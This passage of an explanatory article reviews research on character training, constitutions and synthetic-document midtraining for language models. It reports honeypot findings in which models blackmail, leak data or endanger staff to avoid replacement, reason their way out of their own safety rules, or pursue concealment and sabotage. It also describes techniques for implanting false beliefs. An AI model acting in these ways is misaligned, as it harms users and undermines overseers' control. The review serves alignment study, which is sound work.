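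The same two Qwen models gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Character training is unlikely to have made Qwen that much better at pronouns. Both tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of having it write one, so training may have changed how Qwen responds to that format. A developer should read a trained model's written answers to the truthfulness questions before concluding that it has become less truthful.

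The benchmarks didn't cover programming, long-form writing or tool use, and all three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The training data was all chat and reflection. For the dairy's assistant, it would be worth checking whether the concern for the buyer also appears in an email it sends partway through a task.

### Traits that nobody listed

If a description can bring in good behaviour that nobody listed, it can also bring in bad behaviour. *EigenBench* (2025) measures such changes by having models compare each other's replies against a written constitution, and it found that the loving version of Llama had become more loving. *Side Effects of Character Training* used the same method to score 11 personas of Qwen2.5-7B on all 11 constitutions.

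Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points, which makes the underlying score about 2.5 times as high. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for "goodness", the released code's name for the flourishing persona. Qwen had probably already learned most of the traits in the goodness constitution from its earlier training. Training on any other persona, including the loving one, reduced the goodness score. A developer whose list describes ordinary decency may see little improvement, and training on an unrelated list could make the model less decent.

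The most worrying result was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Putting the sarcasm constitution in a prompt had no such effect. In one scenario, an AI that runs a city's traffic considers hiding its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model's reply begins by mocking the idea, comparing such an AI to "an autonomous traffic dictator". The reply is hostile in tone but seems to oppose the concealment, so the judges may have counted rudeness as malice.

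Another reason for caution is that the judges included the trained models themselves, and a misaligned model may be a bad judge. The main text also says the experiments used the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released, but the appendix describes adapters of a different size, saved after the DPO stage. The sarcasm result may therefore not apply to the full method.

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes a different habit that was not on the list of traits. Its author applied only the first stage to GPT-4.1, using 350 examples of the flourishing persona. The trained model began to explain its good motives without being asked. Asked about being shut down, it said it would accept this for humanity's sake, then added, "That's not just words". In one test, a classifier found the habit in all of the model's private reasoning, a higher rate than in any other model tried.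 The model also seemed overfitted and was sometimes close to incoherent.

This habit went against the prompt used to generate the examples, which specifically told the model not to comment on its traits. It probably came from how the examples were written. Before each reply, the model repeated its traits and reasoned about how to satisfy them, and some of that reasoning seems to have carried over into the replies. A developer could look for this with the pattern counts described earlier.

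A commenter on the post objected to the wording of one trait, "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests." The sentence describes good behaviour but implies that the model has interests opposed to humanity's and is holding them back. Under the persona selection model, this implication could matter more than the instruction. "I'd never falsify a log, however tempting" has the same problem, because it implies that the assistant is tempted to falsify logs.

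Developers would benefit from knowing in advance how far a trait will spread. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports some regularity in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers trained all the weights, the rate at which a persona appeared in new subjects was often linearly related to its rate in the training subject, after a standard rescaling of both rates. Unsafe personas spread more when training changed only the earlier layers than when it changed the later ones.

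### Describing the assistant or giving it a procedure

A developer can write the same trait as a statement of identity or as a procedure. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared the two in Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. The trait was a specific degree of caution about money and other resources. The ideal agent values x dollars at

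u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

and so regards a coin flip for $100 as worth about $38. It would take a sure $40 instead of the coin flip, but it would turn down a sure $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600. The researchers want this trait for safety reasons, because a misaligned AI that dislikes risk might accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion.

Some of the 12 constitutions contained statements such as "I am risk-averse", and others contained procedures that began "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Each model was trained to minimize the reverse KL divergence, measured on its own outputs, from a frozen copy of itself that had a constitution in its prompt. The training questions were open-ended and never used the test's format, which was a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

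Statements of identity worked better than procedures on all four models. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the results worse, especially on Gemma. The amount of training had a larger effect than most of these choices. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first 2 million tokens, then improved sharply until they nearly matched their prompted teachers. The Qwen models improved early but levelled off well below their prompted teachers, so a developer who tried only one family could misjudge how well the method works.

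The researchers also changed the form of the test, for example by making the model act through a tool or divide a budget freely. On four of these variations, the best students averaged 0.90 and 0.95 on the two Qwen models, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for models trained on the original menu format. The Qwen results support the idea that a description carries over to unfamiliar situations, but the student scores are for the best of 12 students, and on Gemma the models trained on menus did as well or better.

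The larger Gemma student was also too cautious on every question near the point of indifference, so it had not learned the right degree of caution. For the records trait, a similar excess would be an assistant that adds warnings to a shopping list. In all four models, training unintentionally increased the preference for immediate rewards.

### Reasons behind the rules

Another choice is whether to explain why the assistant follows its rules. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that explanations were important, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that they made little difference. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether training had worked. The other three were to avoid harm, be honest and never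 game an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the preference for America.

Training combined generated documents, context distillation and RL with a judge. The models learned the reasons as well as the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Yet all three scored similarly on most tests of honesty and misalignment. This result may not hold for other kinds of reasons, because "America's lead in AI depends on it" is a strange reason for refusing to help someone hurt people. A constitution that cited harm to the victims might have given a different result.

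The researchers then used RL to reward the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same RL. By the end, they gave harmful answers almost as often as the original model. Models trained without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the rule didn't cause it.

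The reasoning did differ. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. Character training had made the models more likely to reason about their rules, and after the new rewards, they used much of that reasoning to find exceptions.

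## Training on documents about the specification

Example conversations show a model what to do, but several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose that in every training conversation about records, the assistant leaves a gap blank and explains it. A model could learn that people who rely on a record need the truth, or it could learn to keep its employer out of legal trouble, which made-up readings might cause. Both rules give the same answer about the dairy's log, but they give different answers when a manager wants an accident report that leaves out a faulty safety guard.

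Some developers therefore add an earlier stage, in which the model trains on generated articles, reports and stories about the specification. They call this synthetic document training, or midtraining when it comes between pretraining and chat training. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how it might work. If R₁ and R₂ are two possible rules and E is the set of examples, then

P(R₁|E) / P(R₂|E) = [ P(E|R₁) / P(E|R₂) ] · [ P(R₁) / P(R₂) ]

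When both rules predict the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the examples don't change the odds. Developers hope that documents will shift the second ratio, the odds before the model sees any examples. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the formula suggests that documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous, and that a few examples that fit only one rule could outweigh the documents.

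### Writing the documents

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic use Claude to generate a varied set of documents. Claude first lists about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and drafts several documents for each subtype with the constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft. A final step scores the rewritten documents against the constitution and discards those that score poorly.

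For the records clause, the type might be a trade magazine and the subtype a column for dairy managers who distrust software. In the draft, the columnist complains that an assistant refused to fill in three missing readings, then admits that the buyer was glad to know about the gap. Anthropic's instructions allow such criticism because a mix of tones is closer to real text. They rule out dates, links, experts with credentials and overused surnames such as Chen and Smith. Any quote from Claude must fit the constitution, since a model could learn bad behaviour from documents that show it behaving badly.

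The model trains on these documents as it did on web pages, with no user or assistant turns. The loss has the same form as in SFT, but it covers every token instead of only the assistant's replies.

Some of the best evidence on what makes such documents work comes from research on false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents describing a world where, for instance, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Documents worked better when they stated the fact directly and didn't contradict the rest of the invented background. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions mentioned were famous or invented. Revising the documents once helped, but revising them a second time did not. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, more variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions,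 but it greatly improved how well the model used the fact in other tasks.

The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The full set of 40,000 cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. To stop models from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations, the researchers put a tag before each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

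### Two values from the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. The examples were conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable or because it is American. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation, generated documents about each specification, and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set of documents. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

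After training on the cheese conversations, the model with the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese conversations, showed weaker effects.

A critic could object that documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever it later learns about cheese. To check this, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. If the documents change how a model interprets the examples, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. With T as the strength of the value, this means

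T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave 12 comparisons. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. A Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. They had to recreate some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model only once, so their results are noisy too. The cheese experiment shows that documents can steer how a model generalises, but apparently not reliably.

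### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues next tried the method on a more serious problem, self-preservation. Their specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The tests were honeypots like Anthropic's, in which a model could leak a company's data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The training conversations were much simpler, each with a single exchange.

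The baseline was the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, which trains on reasoning as well as answers. The table shows the share of trials with harmful actions that Li and colleagues reported, and the share that Baines and colleagues found when they retested the models Li's team released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Measured again | Qwen3-32B, reported | Measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
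| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the conversations alone removed most of the harmful behaviour, and the documents lowered it by only about 3 more points in the second measurement.

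Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning produced better results on both models than training only on conversations with reasoning. This is useful for a developer who would rather not train on chains of thought.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer with reasoning and 60 times fewer without. At the largest numbers of conversations, though, training Qwen3 on reasoning conversations alone worked as well as adding the documents, with both methods close to zero. Either the documents mainly reduce the number of conversations needed, or the test had become too easy to show any remaining benefit.

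The models in the agentic tests had already had instruction training, unlike the base models in the cheese experiment, as one of the researchers explained in the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*. The results in the table therefore come from training a finished assistant on the documents. A commenter had argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any concept of itself, so that it takes the document as a description of who it is rather than as a role it had better play for now. The experiments didn't compare the two orders, so this is still a guess.

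### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Because the documents discuss whatever is in the specification, developers can use this method to compare specifications. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules. The second added the values and reasons behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was the same length as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each.

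The bare version of the records clause would be "never help make up entries". The second version would add that people who weren't there will use the record to decide what is safe. The third would specifically prohibit inventing readings, backdating signatures, and copying values from the day before.

Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

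| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This fits Anthropic's decision to explain most of the guidance in its constitution. Good reasons may help because they show what a rule is for, which makes loopholes harder to argue for. If so, an arbitrary reason would add nothing. That may be why reasons made so little difference to Khursheed and colleagues' models, since the reasons in their constitutions had little to do with the behaviour. Nobody has yet tested good and bad reasons side by side. The rates on Qwen3 are also so low that the gap between reasons and subrules is weak evidence.

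### Anthropic's constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's research began with the theory that Claude had resorted to blackmail because its safety training didn't cover the situation. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that in such cases the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more willing to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

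Because stories may have been part of the problem, the researchers gave a base model the constitution and had it write fiction about a superintelligent AI that lives by it. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat data, significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypot tests, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure the psychology matters, and any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

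The best mixture of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a series of models trained on document sets of increasing size, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The later chat training used generic data, so the improvement didn't depend on demonstrations of the constitution. But this method took far more data than the difficult-advice conversations, which improved the score with 3 million tokens.

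Kutasov and colleagues also turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer things about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model gets its knowledge mostly from documents and learns from chats how to use it. Training on chats full of unfamiliar claims could therefore teach it that the assistant makes things up.

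Documents may also do better partly because the model trains on every token. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, synthetic chats also did worse than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, but they did equally well once it covered the user's messages too. It would be worth repeating Anthropic's comparison with that change.

Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The difference remained after training on conversations that followed the constitution, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. A developer testing the records clause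 should therefore ask the model what it would do itself, not what the assistant in the documents would do.

One experiment tested whether the effect survives RL. Four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them trained on the documents, went through RL on tasks about avoiding harm. Those three kept their lead over the fourth throughout. This is encouraging, but RL that rewards harmless behaviour is the kind least likely to weaken the effect.

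### How firmly a model believes what it has read

Slocum and colleagues studied whether a model trained on documents believes them or merely repeats them. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared training on documents with using a persuasive system prompt and with editing facts directly in the weights.

The researchers first tested whether the model used each fact in related work. For the fact about cake temperature, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompts and documents both did well, and direct editing did badly. The researchers then applied pressure, for example by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave in. The models trained on documents mostly held their position,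 and some tried to persuade the other model. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

Implausible facts didn't hold up as well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to find the error in a text. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on a smaller Llama model's internal activations, and these distinguished all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probability the model assigned to a false statement before training explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well it was implanted.

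A specification has an advantage here because nothing in pretraining contradicts a claim that a certain assistant leaves gaps in records blank. A claim that the assistant never makes mistakes would be harder to implant. But Slocum and colleagues studied facts, not values, which they list as a limitation. A model could firmly believe that Claude is honest and still lie, which is one possible explanation for the gap between what it reports about Claude and what it reports about itself.

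Implanting facts this way can also do damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. This supports Anthropic's rule against made-up details. Sutradhar and Roger's method, which trains one model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt, did less damage, but the model abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily when a user pushed back.

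*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different worry, that capable models, which are good at recognising generated text, might notice that stories about virtuous AIs are fabricated and come to mistrust the people who wrote them. In a reply, a defender of the method proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and doubts that this would weaken their effect. Slocum and colleagues' results offer some support, since the apparent credibility of a source hardly mattered and beliefs persisted in models that knew about the technique. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the worry remains, but being open about the stories would have little downside for a developer.

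### Fictional scenarios about other AIs

Anthropic's documents are mostly about Claude, but other researchers have used stories about AIs in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data that included about 1 percent synthetic text in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the web text lowered this rate to 31 percent, and adding stories in which the AI chooses well lowered it to 9 percent. Adding stories in which the AI chooses badly raised it to 51 percent.

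After chat training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as using them throughout. Training on the stories lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

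Random guessing would score 50 percent on such a test, so the ordinary model, at 45 percent, may have had hardly any preference. The researchers had also written thousands of stories for each of 2,671 test questions, and a commenter on the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the stories and the questions. That similarity can't fully explain the effect, because the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 questions with no matching stories. But those questions had the same two-option format. Tice and colleagues say that more realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their small models couldn't handle.

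OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same stories on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 stories about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of stories about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

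On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations, the difference mostly disappeared. The models trained on good and bad stories scored about the same on five of seven tests. The good stories helped on a blackmail test, but the bad ones produced better behaviour on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good stories was best at not falsifying logs but worst on a test of checking long documents.

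In conversation, models trained on either kind of story did at least as well as models trained on none. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind makes the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour faster in later RL. OpenAI also says the stories may have made the models better at recognising tests.

### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Main test | Effect of documents |
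|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Stories about AIs in general | Chat training, no RL | Two-option questions | Large |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of the model's own specification | Conversations that follow the specification | Agentic honeypots | Large on one model, smaller on the other |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | Generic chat data, in some runs RL on avoiding harm | Honeypots, constitution questions, a broader audit | Large, and lasting through RL |
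| OpenAI | Stories from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety training | Realistic chats and tasks with tools | Little, except on blackmail |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail is the only scenario that both Anthropic and OpenAI tested, and good documents reduced it in both companies' tests. Many of the strongest positive results come from similar honeypots, while OpenAI's other tests are much broader.

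The content of the documents explains some of the difference, since OpenAI's stories describe other AIs and contain no rules for the model itself. It can't explain all of the difference, because Anthropic's first stories were also about fictional AIs and still helped. The later training probably matters more. Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without conversations that demonstrate the specification, and OpenAI's models weren't trained on any such conversations. OpenAI's RL also rewarded only correct answers, while Anthropic's rewarded avoiding harm.

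*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* presents Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash as a close follow-up to Li and colleagues. In that work, too, documents and demonstrations worked well together. None of these studies tested a model on realistic tasks after training it on documents about its own specification and then putting it through long RL on mathematics and code. Most leading models now go through that kind of RL, so this is the experiment a developer would most like to see.

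### Documents against contrary examples

Baines and colleagues studied an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That rate fell to 13 percent when they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter.

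Bayes' rule would predict this. Suppose the documents set the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the charter, and each contrary example is ten times likelier under the profit rule. Three contrary examples would then bring the odds back to even. In practice the documents offer some protection. When Baines and colleagues added 2 percent contrary examples to Li and colleagues' training on Qwen2.5, harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents, but reached 65 percent without them. With 20 percent contrary examples, the model trained with the documents returned to its original rate of harmful actions.

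The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the demonstrations covered only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time with the documents and 19 percent without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the rates were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank further when the researchers used general descriptions in place of documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses. A developer who wants a model to follow the records clause should therefore include worked cases in the documents as well as in the conversations.

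RL also weakened the effect. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the task through SFT, but by only 8 points when it learned through RL. When the model reasoned, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The ships are a simple setting, and most conditions had a single training run. Baines and colleagues also used public methods and expect the leading companies to have better ones. But after the 164 contrary examples, the model was still about as likely as before to describe the charter correctly and to say it preferred following the rules to making a profit, which matters for anyone who checks a model by talking to it.

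## Measuring what was absorbed and what was lost

The natural baseline for a trained model is the original model with the guidance in its prompt, because that is what the developer would otherwise use. For the records clause, the developer runs three versions on the same requests: the original model without the clause, the original model with the clause in its prompt, and the student without the clause. The sampling settings and the rest of the system prompt stay the same. The judge receives the clause but no information about which version wrote each reply. A fourth version, the student with the clause back in its prompt, tests whether restoring the text does any harm.

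### The share of the gap closed

With a score for each of the first three versions, the developer can calculate

share of the gap closed = (student − unprompted) / (prompted − unprompted)

On the ten language tasks that Snell and colleagues used, the original model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them, and the student scored 34.7. Instructions raised the original model's score by 34.4 points, and the student scored 25.7 points above the original model without instructions, which is 75 percent of that gain. Researchers who train strong models with supervision from weaker ones use a formula of the same form, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues.

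The student's gain as a share of the prompted gain can exceed 100 percent because the prompted score isn't a ceiling. In one of Ye and colleagues' safety experiments, the scores were 30.7 unprompted, 69.5 prompted and 83.1 for the student, which gives 135 percent. In a medical experiment they were 68.4, 72.2 and 76.7, which gives 218 percent. Practice on similar questions can raise the student's score whatever the prompt contains, so the gain may not all come from absorbing the prompt. To measure the effect of practice, the developer can train a second student in the same way from a teacher without the prompt and see how much of the gain remains.

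The figure of 218 percent also depends on a gap of only 3.8 points between the prompted and unprompted scores. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could be off by 3. If the true gap were 7 points, the same student would have closed 119 percent of it, and if it were 2 points, 415 percent. When the prompt doesn't improve the score, the share is meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats its version of the measure as invalid in the equivalent case. Many clauses in a specification require behavior a model already shows, so a developer should report the three scores as well as the share.

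The prompted model and the student can also behave differently despite having equal scores. If each follows a clause in 90 percent of test cases, but they fail on none of the same ones, they disagree on 20 percent of the cases. A useful additional measure is how often the two get the same verdict on the same request.

### How a rare rule disappears

Suppose that the specification improves the model's behaviour on all requests, including the 1 percent that involve records. Suppose also that the student learns everything in the specification except the clause about records.

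| | Other requests (99%) | Requests about records (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unprompted | 60% | 20% | 59.6% |
| Original model, prompted | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Student | 90% | 20% | 89.3% |

The student has closed 98 percent of the gap on average, but none of it on the rule about records. To notice this, the developer has to calculate the share of the gap closed for each rule.

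Rare rules are also the ones that some training methods are likely to miss. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, measured this with mathematics problems. They had three models attempt each problem 128 times and sorted the problems by success rate. They then gave a teacher hints drawn from an earlier attempt and a reference solution, and compared the student's improvement with the teacher's. On problems the model had already solved more than 60 percent of the time, on-policy distillation kept much of the teacher's improvement and did better than off-policy distillation. On problems it had never solved, the teacher did much better with the hints and off-policy students learned a good deal from it, but on-policy students barely improved.

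Hao and colleagues explain this by the order in which a student learns the parts of a new reply. The teacher gives feedback only on text the student has written, so the student can't learn the second half of a reply until it starts producing the first. To test this, they trained models on invented facts, such as the name of someone's coach, with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Off-policy students learned answers of all four lengths quickly, while on-policy students learned the shortest first and the longest last.

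To fix this, they let the teacher rewrite only the part of a student's reply that went wrong. In the dairy example, the teacher would keep the student's opening and replace the sentence that invents the readings. This method beat the strongest rival methods by 2.65 to 7.46 percent on mathematics, coding and two simulated environments. The analysis used mathematics hints rather than rules of behaviour, but a developer could apply it to a specification by grouping the clauses by how often the original model follows them unprompted, then calculating the share of the gap closed for each group.

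### How many test cases a rule needs

A test of 1,000 random requests would include about 10 that involve records. If the student invents entries in 20 percent of such cases, there is still an 11 percent chance that all 10 replies will be fine. Suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. With no failures in n relevant cases, this requires

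0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 59. Finding 59 relevant cases by random sampling would take about 5,900 requests, so it is far cheaper to write them. If one of the replies fails, the developer needs 93 cases to support the same claim.

Comparing the student with the prompted model takes more cases. The developer needs about 140 for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 95 to 85 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The cases should also differ in substance, since 140 rewordings of the supervisor's message would only test how the model treats one dairy.

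### Four questions about each rule

A single score for a rule combines several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. A model may know a rule without following it, follow it only in situations like those in its training data, or follow it where it shouldn't.

| Question | A test for the records clause |
|---|---|
| Can the model state the rule? | Ask what it does when a record that other people rely on has a gap |
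| Can it apply the rule? | A supervisor at another food company has a gap in a temperature log |
| Can it apply the rule in unfamiliar settings? | While using tools to tidy a spreadsheet, the model finds a week of missing rainfall readings, and nobody mentions them |
| Does it refrain where the rule doesn't apply? | A trainer wants an invented temperature log, clearly labelled as an exercise for new staff |

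The last question needs more test cases than it usually gets. If a rule applies to 1 percent of requests and the student also applies it to 1 percent of the rest, about half of its applications are mistakes. Showing that the student misapplies the rule to less than 1 percent of those other requests takes 299 cases without an error. Most of these cases should be near misses like the trainer's request, because a model is unlikely to bring up missing data when asked for a poem.

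The prompted model needs the same four tests, because it makes mistakes too. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests models that judge conversations against a policy in their prompt. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled the exception's condition, while missing other details that ruled it out. GPT-5.5 handled one type of conditional rule correctly but failed when the benchmark restated the rule in the terms of a fictional framework. A student that faithfully copies its prompted version will copy these errors, and they will count as success in the share of the gap closed.

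### Training a business policy into a model

The most complete test of this kind is in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon. Companies that use AI agents for customer service put their business rules in the prompt, and these rules can reach about 50,000 tokens. The researchers trained such policies into two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

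They sorted the rules in a policy by how an agent uses them:

- Factual rules give information, such as that a refund takes five to seven business days.
- Behavioural rules apply throughout a task, such as listing the details of a change and getting the user's consent before making it.
- Simple conditional rules depend on one condition, such as that a passenger can't cancel a trip after flying.
- Complex conditional rules have conditions within conditions, such as a baggage allowance that depends on both the ticket class and the passenger's membership level.

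The researchers wrote software that generates artificial policies, databases and requests. They controlled the difficulty by varying the number of tasks in the policy and the depth of the nested conditions. In a typical policy, an agent looks up a few records, calculates five values from them and submits the results with a tool. A task counts as a success only if every action is right.

Success rates fell as depth increased, even with the policy in the prompt. With five types of task, Qwen3's success rate fell from 82 percent at a depth of one to 62 percent at two and 53 percent at three. With twelve types, it fell from 71 to 25 to 11 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 47 to 3 to 0 percent.

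As a baseline, the researchers replaced the policy with a short identifier, such as "#P71067", and fine-tuned the models on up to 30,000 worked examples with written reasoning. Their own method first trains the models on data matched to each type of rule. A language model sorts the rules by type, then writes paraphrases and questions about all of them, demonstrations of the behavioural ones, and thousands of practice scenarios for each conditional one. The models being fine-tuned train on every token of this material before they start on the worked examples. The table gives success rates for policies with five types of task and 30,000 worked examples.

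| Model | Depth of conditions | Policy in the prompt | Worked examples only | Matched data, then worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |

A model without the policy can hardly guess which values to calculate, so zero is a reasonable assumption for the unprompted score. On that assumption, training Qwen3 on worked examples alone closed 95 percent of the gap at a depth of one and 68 percent at depths of two and three. Training it on the matched data closed 98, 92 and 89 percent at depths of one, two and three. Nested conditions were therefore harder to absorb than simple ones, even after allowing for how much harder they were to follow in the prompt.

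For Qwen2.5 at a depth of three, the share is 8,500 percent, because the prompted model could hardly do these tasks and learned to do them in training. This is useful to a company that wants the tasks done, but the share doesn't measure how faithfully the model absorbed the text.

The matched data helped most when worked examples were scarce. With 1,000 examples, it raised Qwen3's success rate from 3 to 44 percent at a depth of one, and from 1 to 16 percent at a depth of three. Some of that gain comes simply from more training, since a policy can yield up to 125,000 practice scenarios. Comparisons with partial versions of the method are fairer. At a depth of three, removing the practice scenarios lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points, depending on the number of worked examples. Using the same material in ordinary fine-tuning instead of a separate earlier stage lowered it by 5 to 11 points.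 Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

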